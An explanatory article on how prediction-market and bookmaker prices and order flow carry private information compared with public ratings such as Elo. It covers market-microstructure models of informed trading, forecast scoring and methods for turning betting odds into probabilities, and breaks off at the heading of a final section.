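# Prediction and betting markets as a source of hidden information: trading data compared with public ratings

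## What the markets record and what public ratings record

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People were already betting on the choice of the next pope in 1503, and the University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic markets for the US presidential election of 1988. These markets interest forecasters because someone who knows something about the event can make money by trading on it, and the trade moves a public price, which may then reflect some of that knowledge. A public rating is a score or forecast that somebody publishes without any trading, such as a chess player's Elo rating, an average of opinion polls or an analyst's estimate of next quarter's sales.

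In an invented football match, the home side has an Elo rating of 1700 and the visitors 1600. A bookmaker offers odds of 1.80 on a home win, so a winning $1 bet returns $1.80, including the stake. On an exchange, a contract that pays $1 if the home side wins last traded at 54 cents.

The two Elo ratings come from past results and a formula, and only another match can change them. The bookmaker's staff set the odds from results, team news and the bets coming in, and nobody else can alter them. The 54 cents is the price of the last trade between two customers, and anyone with an account and some money can move it. Suppose the home side's striker tears a hamstring in training and the club keeps quiet. A friend of the physiotherapist can sell at 54 cents within the minute. The bookmaker will lengthen the odds on a home win when its staff hear of the injury or notice who is betting against the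 home side, but the ratings will stay at 1700 and 1600 until the match is played.

### The contract, the order book and other ways to bet

The exchange contract has two sides. YES pays $1 if the home team wins, and NO pays $1 if it draws or loses. Someone who buys YES at 54 cents gains 46 cents or loses 54, and breaks even on average if the home team has a 54% chance of winning. That is why people read the price as a probability. The reading is rough, since fees and biases (and, in a bookmaker's odds, a profit margin) must be removed to get the implied probability.

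Kalshi, a US exchange under federal regulation since 2020, and Polymarket, which began as a cryptocurrency platform, are the two largest markets of this kind. Both run an order book, a list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, 5,010 YES contracts are on offer at 74 cents, and buyers are bidding 71 cents for another 75,000. Kalshi's *Orderbook responses* explains that a bid for YES at some price is also an offer of NO at $1.00 minus that price, so the same book has NO on offer at 29 cents and a bid for it at 26. A trader who wants 10,000 YES contracts at once raises the price by buying all 5,010 at 74 cents and paying more for the rest.

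The trader who accepts a waiting offer is the taker, and the one whose offer was waiting is the maker. Takers pay to trade immediately, and makers hope to earn the gap between the two sides. Kalshi's *Makers and takers* describes the ideal case, in which a maker's orders on both sides find takers. In the book above, the maker would buy YES at 71 cents and NO at 26, spending 97 cents on a pair certain to pay $1. This seldom happens. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, Bartlett and O’Hara (2026) found that makers typically keep whatever position they end up with until the contract settles. A maker who has sold to someone better informed can therefore lose the full difference between the trade price and the final $1 or $0 value. Bartlett and O’Hara quote the exchange as saying that large institutional market makers account for about 5% of matched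 bids, and that over 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, account for the rest.

A bookmaker sets the price, takes the other side of every bet it accepts and bears the loss if the price was wrong. In the economist Steven Levitt's 2004 study of American football betting, which Bartlett and O'Hara discuss, bookmakers relied on specialist odds-makers who forecast at least as well as any bettor. An exchange has no odds-maker. Its operator matches customers with one another and collects fees, and the customers' own bids and offers set the price.

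Pooled or parimutuel betting, common at racecourses, has no fixed price while betting is open. All stakes go into one pot, the operator takes a cut and the winners divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. If bettors put $600 on the home side, $250 on the draw and $150 on the visitors, and the operator keeps 10%, a home win pays out $900, or $1.50 for each dollar staked on it. Another $300 on the home side just before kick-off would cut that to $1.30 for everyone who backed the home side, including those who bet days earlier.

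### Order flow

Order flow is the sequence of trades with their direction and size. Direction takes a moment's thought, because every trade has a buyer and a seller, and over any period the contracts bought must equal the contracts sold. The convention is to give each trade the direction of its taker, the person who wanted to trade badly enough to accept somebody else's price. Kalshi's *Order direction* sets out the exchange's own rule: public trade records report the taker's side, and buying NO counts as the same thing as selling YES. Net order flow is then buying minus selling of YES. Five invented trades in the match contract might look like this:

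| Time | Taker buys | Contracts | YES price | Contribution to net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | YES | 200 | $0.54 | +200 |
| 14:02:41 | NO | 150 | $0.53 | −150 |
| 14:03:05 | YES | 500 | $0.54 | +500 |
| 14:03:06 | YES | 300 | $0.55 | +300 |
| 14:04:30 | NO | 100 | $0.54 | −100 |

Volume is 1,250 contracts and net flow is +750. The price began and ended at 54 cents, so someone watching only the price would not see that takers bought four times as many YES contracts as they sold.

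Researchers who study stock trades usually have to guess which side started each one. Kalshi's data identifies that side, and because every contract settles at $1 or $0, researchers can also calculate exactly what the maker in each trade gained or lost. Dune, a data service that republishes Kalshi's records, notes in *Market trades* that a taker who sells YES appears as a buyer of NO, so a fan cashing in an old bet looks the same as a stranger placing a new one against the team. Kalshi also leaves traders' identities out of the data. Polymarket's public records show the account behind each trade but, as Bartlett and O'Hara point out, lack the waiting bids and offers that Kalshi publishes. Bookmakers usually publish prices but not their customers' bets, so most public information about order flow comes from exchanges.

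### The size of the markets

Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket was $0.8 billion in July 2024. It reached $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's analysis for the Pew Research Center, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (Everything-PR, 2026) cites figures from the data site DeFi Rate for October 2026, when volume was $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on Polymarket US.

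Those totals greatly overstate the money at stake. Volume here measures potential payouts rather than the cash traders paid, so a contract bought for two cents adds a dollar to volume (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume*, 2026). The distortion is worst for parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. On one Saturday in September, Kalshi recorded $3.01 billion of volume. Long-shot parlays made up 38% of it, or over $1.1 billion, on stakes of $4.1 million (Tupikova, *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, 2026). In the third quarter, parlays accounted for roughly $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in volume (Gouker, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, 2026).

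Most of the trading is on sport. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that sports and combination contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume at face value in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Political trading comes in bursts. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that traders put $2.7 billion through the two exchanges on the 2026 US midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

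Traders range from small accounts to institutions. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed nearly 12,000 active accounts for six weeks in mid-2026 and found a median of 46 trades per account, with an average trade worth $6.50. About a tenth of the accounts made 1,000 trades or more. On Kalshi, institutions (excluding market makers) traded $26.3 billion in October, up from $622.7 million in April, according to company figures given to Chernikova. Trading is thin outside the popular events. The trades that Bartlett and O'Hara studied were spread across 478,167 markets, an average of 87 trades each.

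### Public ratings and the Elo formulas

Public ratings draw on different kinds of information. Elo and similar systems use results alone. Official rankings, such as the one in professional tennis, also use results, but they add up points under rules that a governing body chose, often as much for fairness or tournament entry as for forecasting. A poll average combines what samples of voters told pollsters over the past days or weeks. An analyst's forecast rests on judgement and can draw on anything the analyst has heard.

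Elo is the easiest to inspect, because the whole method fits in two lines. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess in 1960. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, a set of lecture slides from University College Dublin, adapts it to football by scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 0. If the two teams have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for team A is

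E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the match, in which A actually scored S_A, its new rating is

R_A(new) = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

Every team starts at 1500. The 400 sets the scale, so a 400-point lead gives an expected result of 0.91. K sets how much one result changes the rating, and Whelan found that K = 27 gave the best forecasts in a large collection of European league matches.

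For the home side in the example, E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64. If it wins, its rating rises by 27 × (1 − 0.64) = 9.7 points to 1709.7, and the visitors' rating drops by the same amount to 1590.3. The home side loses 3.8 points for a draw and 17.3 for a defeat, because ratings change more when the result is further from E. The 0.64 counts a draw as half a win, while the 54-cent contract pays nothing for a draw, so the two are not directly comparable. A 54% chance of winning and a 26% chance of a draw give an expected result of 0.67.

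Such a rating uses only what has already happened on the pitch. It leaves out the striker's hamstring injury and any tactical match-up that suits one side, and it reflects a change in playing conditions only after enough matches have shown the effect. When football resumed behind closed doors during the Covid pandemic, there were almost no past results from such matches to learn from. Bookmakers' handicaps nevertheless implied at once that home advantage had halved from about a quarter of a goal per match, and Whelan reports that later results matched this almost exactly. Ratings based on judgement are less limited, because an analyst may well know about the injury.

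Some questions have no public rating. In February 2026 Kalshi ran a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, and 888,006 contracts traded in a week. Bartlett and O'Hara recount, from reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, that Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, his fraternity brothers bought NO, and the price of YES fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. The contract settled at NO. Latent information is knowledge like the fraternity brothers', which bears on the outcome but appears in no published source.

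### Scoring a forecast

Comparing prices with ratings requires a way to score them, and three measures recur in the research. An example with eight invented matches, four of them won by the home side, shows how the measures differ. Forecaster A gave four of the home sides a 75% chance, and three of them won. A gave the other four a 25% chance, and one won. Forecaster B gave the same two groups 60% and 40%, and Forecaster C gave every home side 50%.

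| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% and 25% | Yes | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| B | 60% and 40% | No | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| C | 50% throughout | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The teams to which A gave a 75% chance won three times in four, so A is calibrated. B is not, because the teams to which it gave a 60% chance also won three times in four. C is calibrated too, despite having no information about the teams, so calibration alone is a weak reason to trust a forecast.

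The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 or 0. Lower is better. For A, six matches have a gap of 0.25 and two have a gap of 0.75, so the score is (6 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625) / 8 = 0.19. Differences between Brier scores tend to look small. Someone who correctly gives the favourite a 60% chance in every match can expect a score of 0.24, against 0.25 for C's constant 50% forecast, and it takes many matches to distinguish that difference from luck.

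R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for after a regression has fitted the best straight line between the two. A's squared errors add up to 1.5 and C's to 2, so A accounts for a quarter of the variation and has an R-squared of 0.25. B has the same R-squared because its forecasts are too close together and the regression stretches them to fit the outcomes. R-squared therefore measures how well a forecast separates strong teams from weak ones, but not miscalibration, which the Brier score penalises.

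### Two claims

People who recommend watching betting markets often treat two claims as one. The first is that market prices forecast better than public ratings. Prices have an advantage because traders can read the ratings, which don't incorporate trading data. In Whelan's football data, bookmakers' odds do forecast better than Elo ratings. A fair test compares the accuracy of prices and ratings taken at the same moment for the same events.

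The second claim is that the trades carry information that the current price lacks. This does not follow from the first claim, and the two are to some extent in tension, because a price that quickly reflects what traders know will do well against ratings but leave little more to learn from the order flow. In the five trades above, the price was 54 cents before and after takers bought a net 750 contracts. If the price already reflects whatever those buyers knew, the best forecast is still about 54%. Otherwise, the home side's chance is higher, and a forecast that uses both price and order flow should score better over many matches than one that uses the price alone.

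## How private information moves a price

Economists have had a general argument since 1945 for why prices gather private knowledge, such as the news of the striker's injury. Exact models followed in the 1980s. Most of them concern stocks, but they suit event contracts at least as well, because everyone eventually finds out what a contract was worth.

### Knowledge of time and place

The general argument comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. A committee of experts can collect scientific knowledge, Hayek wrote, but much useful knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place" and is held by people on the spot. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows of short-lived opportunities. Prices let other people benefit from such knowledge. If a source of tin disappears, the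 few buyers who hear of it look elsewhere, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin. The users don't need to know whether the price rose because a mine closed or because somebody found a new use for the metal.

Hayek thought that official statistics could never include this kind of knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter. An Elo rating lumps matches together in the same way.

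The price of tin only needs to rise by roughly the right amount, but a contract price has to serve as a probability. Hayek's essay offers no way to calculate how far that price should move when someone who knows about the hamstring injury sells. It also doesn't explain how other traders could tell that sale from one by a fan who needs the cash.

### What a maker learns from each trade

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) calculates how private information moves a price. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, and each may buy one unit at the market maker's asking price or sell one at the bid. Customers are either informed traders, who know more about the outcome than the price reflects, or noise traders, whose trades carry no information about it. The maker knows what share of customers are informed but not which ones, and so faces adverse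 selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Competition between makers keeps their expected profit on every trade at zero.

Suppose that a contract has a 50% chance of settling at YES, that 20% of customers know the outcome and that the others buy or sell at random. If YES is true, all the informed customers buy and so do half of the others, so the next trade is a buy with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If YES is false, only noise traders buy, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of YES after a buy:

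0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The maker therefore asks 60 cents and, by the same reasoning, bids 40. Glosten and Milgrom describe these as prices that the maker will not regret, because the ask already allows for what a purchase implies. Of 100 customers, about 10 are informed buyers, who cost the maker 40 cents each, or $4 in total. Another 40 are noise traders who pay 60 cents for a contract worth 50 on average, which earns the maker $4 and offsets the loss. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes a statement, older than the model, that a maker survives only by gaining more from people who trade for other reasons than it loses to informed traders.

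Longer sequences of trades are easier to follow in odds, which are the chance of YES divided by the chance of NO. A buy is 1.5 times as likely when YES is true as when it is false, so each buy multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each sale divides them by 1.5.

| Trade | Net buys so far | Odds on YES | Trade price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| Buy | 1 | 1.50 | $0.60 |
| Buy | 2 | 2.25 | $0.69 |
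| Sell | 1 | 1.50 | $0.60 |
| Buy | 2 | 2.25 | $0.69 |
| Buy | 3 | 3.38 | $0.77 |

If a is the informed share and n the number of net buys, then

odds = starting odds × ((1 + a)/(1 − a))^n

The effect of trading on the price depends only on the number of buys minus the number of sales. Three buys in a row would also have brought the price to 77 cents, as would 103 buys and 100 sales in any order. Net order flow therefore sums up all the evidence that trading has produced.

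The price sums up the trades just as well. A forecaster who has the complete list of trades cannot improve on 77%, because the market maker has already used the list to set the price. The list does not help predict the next price either. At 77 cents, the next trade has a 55% chance of being a buy, which would raise the price by 6.4 cents, and a 45% chance of being a sale, which would lower it by 7.9 cents, so the expected change is zero. This is the theoretical case against the claim that trades carry information the current price lacks.

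The case depends on makers correctly estimating the share of customers who are informed. If they believe it is 10% when it is really 20%, three net buys take the price to 65 cents when it should be at 77, and someone who knows the true share can use the order flow to forecast better. If they believe it is 30%, the same three buys take the price too high, to 86 cents. Order flow can therefore hold information that the price lacks whether makers' estimates are too low or too high. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the price of the match contract could have stayed at 54 cents after 750 net purchases only if other news favoured NO, or if makers took the buyers for noise traders. If makers mistook informed buyers for noise traders, 54 cents was too low.

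Glosten and Milgrom's model allows only single-unit trades. In *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, Easley and O'Hara (1987) developed a model in which the size of a trade also changes beliefs about an asset's value, so one order for 500 contracts need not have the same effect as five orders for 100.

The price also approaches the truth faster when a larger share of customers is informed. When YES is true and 20% of customers know it, the price takes about 40 trades on average to pass 95 cents. At 10% it takes about 150, in line with Glosten and Milgrom's rule that halving the informed share roughly quadruples the number of trades. The markets in Bartlett and O'Hara's Kalshi study had 87 trades on average, so a thin market could easily close before its price reflected what its informed traders knew.

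Too many informed traders can also stop a market. The noise traders in the worked example accept any price, but real customers refuse a bad one. In an example with customers who can refuse, Glosten and Milgrom found that if 30% of traders were informed, there could be no asking price at which the maker would break even. Such a market stays shut because no trades take place to reveal the information.

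### A trader who hides among the others

A trader who is sure of the outcome will want more than one contract, and must then consider how buying raises the price. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models that decision. A single insider knows the final value v and chooses an amount x to buy. Noise traders buy a random amount u, which is negative when they sell. Market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price at the value they expect given that total. The noise traders' orders help hide the insider's, since market makers can't tell whose orders they are filling.

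When v and u follow normal distributions, the price is

p = p0 + λ(x + u), with λ = σv / (2σu)

Here p0 is the price before trading, σv is the standard deviation of the value as market makers see it, and σu is the standard deviation of noise trading. Lambda (λ), also called price impact, is how far the price moves for each contract of net order flow. It rises with how much an insider might know and falls as noise traders trade more.

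The insider expects to pay p0 + λx for each contract, so the expected profit is (v − p0 − λx)x. This profit is largest at x = (v − p0)/(2λ), an order that moves the expected price halfway from p0 to v. Beyond that point, each extra contract raises the cost of the rest by more than it earns.

If the price is 50 cents, σv is 20 cents and σu is 1,000 contracts, lambda is 0.01 cents per contract, so 100 contracts move the price by one cent. An insider who knows that the contract is worth 70 cents buys 1,000, expecting to pay 60 cents each and make $100. If noise traders happen to sell 1,000 contracts in the same round, the price stays at 50 cents and nobody else learns what the insider knows.

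One round of trading moves half of the private information into the price, in the sense that it halves the variance of v given what the makers know. The total order flow can't reveal the other half, because makers already used that total to set the price. The insider's own order would reveal v exactly, since only an insider who knows that v is 70 cents buys exactly 1,000 contracts. Kyle's model therefore gives a reason to expect records that identify accounts, such as Polymarket's, to reveal more than anonymous totals, at least until makers study the same records.

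In this model, the price stays just as informative when there is more noise. If σu doubles to 2,000 contracts, lambda halves, the insider buys 2,000 and the expected price is still 60 cents. The insider's expected profit doubles to $200, at the noise traders' expense. Kyle points out that the result depends on an insider who does not mind risk. It would presumably also fail if the insider could not afford the extra contracts.

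When there are many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the buying across them. In the limit of continuous trading, private information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully reflected by the close. A lone insider with a week to trade would therefore leave six-sevenths of the original variance unresolved after the first day. The insider's trades are small compared with the noise traders' orders, but they tend to go in the same direction from one period to the next, while the noise traders' orders have no such pattern. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) note in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* that several competing informed traders bring the price to their information faster than a single one who can take their time.

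Kyle's model assumes that an asset's value is normally distributed, which is a poor fit for a contract that pays $1 or nothing. A one-cent rise also changes the odds much more at 97 cents than at 50. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore convert prices to the logarithm of the odds before estimating lambda.

### Why anyone trades with the informed

Noise traders lose money on average in both models, and neither model explains why they keep trading. Without them there might be no trade at all. In *Information, trade and common knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that if traders begin with nothing to gain from trading and agree on how to interpret evidence, they will not start trading just because some of them receive private information. The reason is that another person's willingness to take the other side of a bet is a sign that the bet is bad.

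Their example involves two people, here called Ann and Ben, and five possible cases. Ann considers an even-money bet on YES against Ben.

| Case | Probability | Chance of YES in this case | Ann learns that it is | Ben learns that it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

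Suppose case 3 occurs. Ann learns that the case is 3 or 4 and gives YES a two-thirds chance. Ben learns that it is 2 or 3 and gives NO a two-thirds chance. Each wants to bet until they consider what the other might know.

In case 1, Ben would know that YES was likely and would refuse the bet. So if Ann learns "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, it must be case 2, where YES has only a 25% chance. Ann should therefore refuse whenever she learns "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5". So if Ann learns "3 or 4" and Ben accepts, it must be case 3, where the bet is a coin toss. If both are even slightly averse to risk, they decline that bet too.

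Prices can still move in this theory. Milgrom and Stokey showed that, if the market reopens after the private information arrives, a set of prices exists that reveals all of it without any trade. Even when prices reveal less, each trader's revised view depends only on the price change, which "swamps" whatever the trader knew privately. Order flow adds nothing to such a price because no one trades. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theory assumes every trader can already work out the equilibrium price, and so doesn't explain how the market reaches it. The objection is fair, and it matters for anyone who wants to learn from trades, because they are studying that process.

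In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) raised the related problem of why anyone would pay to become informed. In their model, some traders pay to observe part of an asset's future return, and the others observe only the price. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, the others would do just as well without the expense, so everyone would stop paying. But the price would then reveal nothing, and a trader could profit by paying for the information, so that situation wouldn't last either.

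Noise resolves the paradox. Grossman and Stiglitz let the supply of the asset vary at random, so the watchers cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or scarce supply. The payers then keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and the payers' information is

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where c is the cost of learning, a is now the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of what they can learn divided by the variance of what they can't. With n = 1 and 2ac = 0.1, ρ² is 0.89, and doubling the cost reduces it to 0.78. The amount of noise is not in the formula. More noise makes learning more profitable, so more traders pay to learn, and the price ends up as informative as before. With no noise at all, the model has no equilibrium.

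Grossman and Stiglitz also considered adding a security that pays 1 if the asset's return beats its average and 0 otherwise, which is essentially an event contract. With two prices to compare, traders who only watched prices could separate news from noise, and again no one would have a reason to pay for information. They concluded that markets with very informative prices are likely to be thin, because their traders hold nearly the same beliefs.

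Some people therefore have to trade for reasons other than information. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"* (2024), quotes an essay in which Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish look for such people. Savers stay away because the bets yield no return overall. Gamblers want quick results. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on one match in progress at a minor tournament. The remaining group, the "sharps", trade on superior analysis and don't much want to trade only with each other. Whitaker and Mazlish suggested a subsidy to make up for the lack of losing traders, and doubted that the markets would grow much even without legal obstacles. They were wrong about growth, but the dominance of sport on Kalshi fits their account of the gamblers.

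Bartlett and O'Hara compared market makers' profits on Kalshi in "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, and "broad-based" markets, which cover subjects such as share indices and inflation. In single-name markets, makers gained 16.34 cents per contract on the 63.4% they won and lost 23.13 cents per contract on the rest, for an average profit of 1.91 cents. In broad-based markets, they averaged 0.82 cents. A spread of a few cents cannot cover losses to informed traders on positions held until settlement, so standard theory implies that makers should abandon single-name markets. They stay because takers there overpay for YES by enough to cover those losses. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the maker earns money through the spread, but Kalshi's makers depend largely on this bias in the price. The price of YES can therefore reflect what informed traders know and still be too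 high.

### The bookmaker's defence

A bookmaker facing insiders can offer worse odds on some outcomes than on others, which competing market makers on an exchange cannot do. If two horses have true chances of 80% and 20%, a winning $1 bet at fair odds returns $1.25 on the favourite and $5 on the longshot. An insider who knows the result therefore makes 25 cents per dollar bet when the favourite wins and $4 when the longshot wins, so the bookmaker most needs protection on the longshot.

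Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, derived a "square root rule", under which the ratio of the bookmaker's prices should equal the square root of the ratio of the true chances. If the true chances are 80% and 20%, their ratio is 4, so the ratio of the prices should be 2. If the prices add up to $1.20, including the bookmaker's margin, the favourite costs 80 cents, which is fair, and the longshot costs 40 cents, which is twice what it is worth. Scaling the prices down to total $1 would remove the margin but give estimated chances of 67% and 33%.

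That pattern is the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced and likely ones underpriced. In Shin's account, it arises even if bettors make no mistakes. Bartlett and O'Hara note that the odds would match the true chances if there were no insiders, and that the bookmaker withdraws when there are too many insiders. In *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, Shin (1992) extended the analysis to bookmakers who compete on price and found the condition under which the bias persists.

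The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Cain, Law and Peel (2003), in *The Favourite-Longshot Bias, Bookmaker Margins and Insider Trading*, found that bookmakers' margins rise with the number of competitors in an event, as a later version of Shin's model predicts. But Whelan's *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) shows that the result depends on what ordinary bettors believe. If they are right on average about the chances, a small proportion of insiders barely changes the pricing of longshots relative to favourites. The bias also appears on Kalshi, where no bookmaker sets the odds, so insiders cannot be its only cause. A bookmaker's price of 40 cents on a 20% chance may therefore reflect fear of inside information, bettors' errors or both, and the price alone does not show which.

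### Many weak signals or a few strong ones

The worked example assumed that a fifth of customers knew the outcome and the rest knew nothing. The maker would quote the same prices and see the same order flow if every customer instead traded on a hunch that was right 60% of the time, because a buy would still have probability 0.6 if YES is true and 0.4 if it is false. These two cases correspond to the two standard explanations of why market prices forecast well. Either a few people know a lot and the price follows their trades, or many people each know a little and their errors cancel out when the price averages their information. It is impossible to tell which is happening from an anonymous list of single trades.

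Records of each trader's bets can show whether private information is concentrated in a few traders or spread evenly among them. If a few people know the answer, their accounts will be on the right side far more often than chance would explain, and removing their trades will make the forecast much less accurate. If knowledge is spread evenly, no account will stand out, and adding traders will improve the price much as adding respondents improves a poll.

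Laboratory markets, in which experimenters hand out the information, have supported both explanations. Bossaerts and colleagues describe early experiments in which prices combined information spread evenly among traders under simple conditions. In later, more complex experiments, prices improved when more of the traders were better informed or better at analysis.

Another test is whether opinions backed by more money deserve more weight. The older marginal trader hypothesis is that unbiased traders who place orders close to the current price keep it accurate. Siemroth (2014) objected in *Why prediction markets work* that a few unbiased people with limited funds cannot always outbid a crowd of biased ones. In Siemroth's model, wealthier traders have more at stake, so they have more reason to do research, and they also move the price further. If that is right, an average of forecasts weighted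 by stake should beat an unweighted one, unless the wealthier traders start out with worse opinions. The theory that markets work by simple averaging gives no reason to expect this advantage.

Bossaerts and colleagues tested the explanations on an 18-month forecasting market with about £70,000 in prizes. An automated market maker set prices by a fixed formula, so 61 net purchases of YES in a two-outcome market multiplied the odds by 1.5 no matter who made them. Kyle's insider buys when the price is below the asset's value and sells when it is above, so the team looked for traders who pushed the price back towards the level at which they had last stopped trading. The team also checked whether each trade improved how well prices ranked events that happened above those that didn't. Trades by these price-sensitive traders improved the ranking, and their larger trades improved it more. Larger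 trades by the other traders made it worse, as random trades would. The same pattern appeared in data from four studies in which researchers bet on whether published experiments would replicate.

This favours the explanation based on a few strong signals, with some reservations. Six of the nine authors worked for Dysrupt Labs, a company that may have a commercial interest in such markets. Human market makers, unlike the automated one, can also adjust to their customers, so they may leave less information in the trades for others to find. The informed group also changed from one question to the next. The trader who met the test most often did so in 64 markets and failed it in 42 others, which suggests that the informed traders in this market were mostly people who happened to know about a particular question, rather than a fixed set of experts.

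## From a quoted price to a probability

To compare a market's forecast with a rating, we first turn prices into probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2.10 on a home win, 3.40 on a draw and 3.80 on an away win. A bet at 2.10 breaks even if the home side wins 1/2.10 of the time, or 47.6%. The same calculation gives 29.4% for the draw and 26.3% for the away win. The three inverse odds add up to 1.0335 because the odds include the bookmaker's margin. The usual correction, normalisation, divides each inverse by that total and gives 46.1%, 28.5% and 25.5%. The total also implies that bettors lose 1 − 1/1.0335, or 3.2%, of what they stake.

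### When longshots carry a bigger margin

Normalisation assumes that the bookmaker takes the same percentage from every bet. Whelan works out what happens otherwise. If an outcome has a true probability P and the bookmaker keeps a share m of the money staked on it, the odds are (1 − m)/P. The normalised probability is then

P × (1 − m̂)/(1 − m)

where m̂ is the margin implied by the total of the inverses. If m is larger than m̂, the result is too high. An invented match shows the size of the error:

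| Outcome | True chance | Margin | Odds | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 60% | 3% | 1.62 | 58.6% |
| Draw | 25% | 6% | 3.76 | 25.2% |
| Away win | 15% | 12% | 5.87 | 16.2% |

Real margins follow this pattern. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, sorted bets on 84,230 European football matches and 58,112 tennis matches into ten groups by normalised probability. In football, bets in the least likely group lost 17% of stakes on average, and those in the most likely group lost 2%. In tennis, the losses were 23% and 3%. At an average overall margin, a normalised probability of 10% therefore corresponds to a true probability of about 8.9% in football and 8.1% in tennis, while a normalised 75% in football is nearer 79%.

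The implied margin also understates bettors' average losses. In the invented match it is 5.2%, although the three margins average 7%, because the formula gives most weight to the most likely outcome. Hegarty and Whelan found an implied loss of 6.5% in football, against an actual average of 7.8% across all available bets. For tennis the figures were 5.4% and about 7.5%. Bets on who will win a whole season are a particularly poor source of probabilities. Whelan (2026), in *Field Size and Margins Across Markets*, notes that they typically carry large margins and that bookmakers may be slow to update the odds.

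### Other ways to convert odds

Several methods take more from longshots than normalisation does. The power method raises every inverse to the same exponent, chosen so that the results add up to 1. Shin's method assumes that the bookmaker set the odds to guard against insiders, and solves for the share of insiders that would make the probabilities add up. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, proposed another, here called the equal-confidence method. It subtracts a multiple of √(1 − inverse) from each inverse, which is meant to leave the bookmaker equally confident of a profit on every outcome. They also fitted an exponent to each bookmaker's past odds and results, then normalised. Applied to the odds of 2.10, 3.40 and 3.80, the methods give:

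| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 46.1% | 28.5% | 25.5% |
| Shin | 46.4% | 28.3% | 25.3% |
| Power | 46.5% | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Equal confidence | 46.6% | 28.3% | 25.1% |
| Fitted exponent of 1.06 | 46.9% | 28.1% | 25.0% |

Goto and colleagues fitted the exponent of 1.06 for Pinnacle, the least biased of the five bookmakers they studied. An exponent of 1 would mean no bias, and the highest of the five was 1.15.

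The methods were tested on 90,014 football matches using log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and giving each result a one-third chance would score 1.0986. Normalised odds scored between 1.0037 and 1.0058, depending on the bookmaker. The best method that needed no past results improved on this by between 0.0002 and 0.0013. The largest of these gains is only about 1.4% of the normalised odds' advantage over the one-third guess. The equal-confidence method was significantly better than its rivals at three of the five bookmakers, and the power method beat it at the other two.

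Draws are an exception to the case for correcting longshot bias. In a comparison of seven bookmakers' odds on ten seasons of Spanish football, *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) found that normalisation tended to give draws a higher probability than Shin's method did. Goto and colleagues found that methods that correct for longshot bias tended to predict too few draws, while normalisation predicted about the right number. They suspect that draws, though usually unlikely, are less affected by the bias than wins are. Someone who only needs the chance of a draw may therefore do best with normalisation, the simplest method.

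### Longshots on the exchanges

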